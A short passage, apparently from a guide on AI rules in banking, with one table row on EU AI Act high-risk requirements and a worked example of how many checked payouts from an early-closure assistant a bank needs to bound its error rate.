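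| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight | Yes, but postponed | Yes, depending on the use |

The US guidance, the Consumer Duty and the AI Act do not set a pass mark on any public benchmark. A bank has to choose its own standard and collect enough evidence to defend it. For example, if staff checked 300 payouts that an early-closure assistant had quoted and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 payouts and find no errors.
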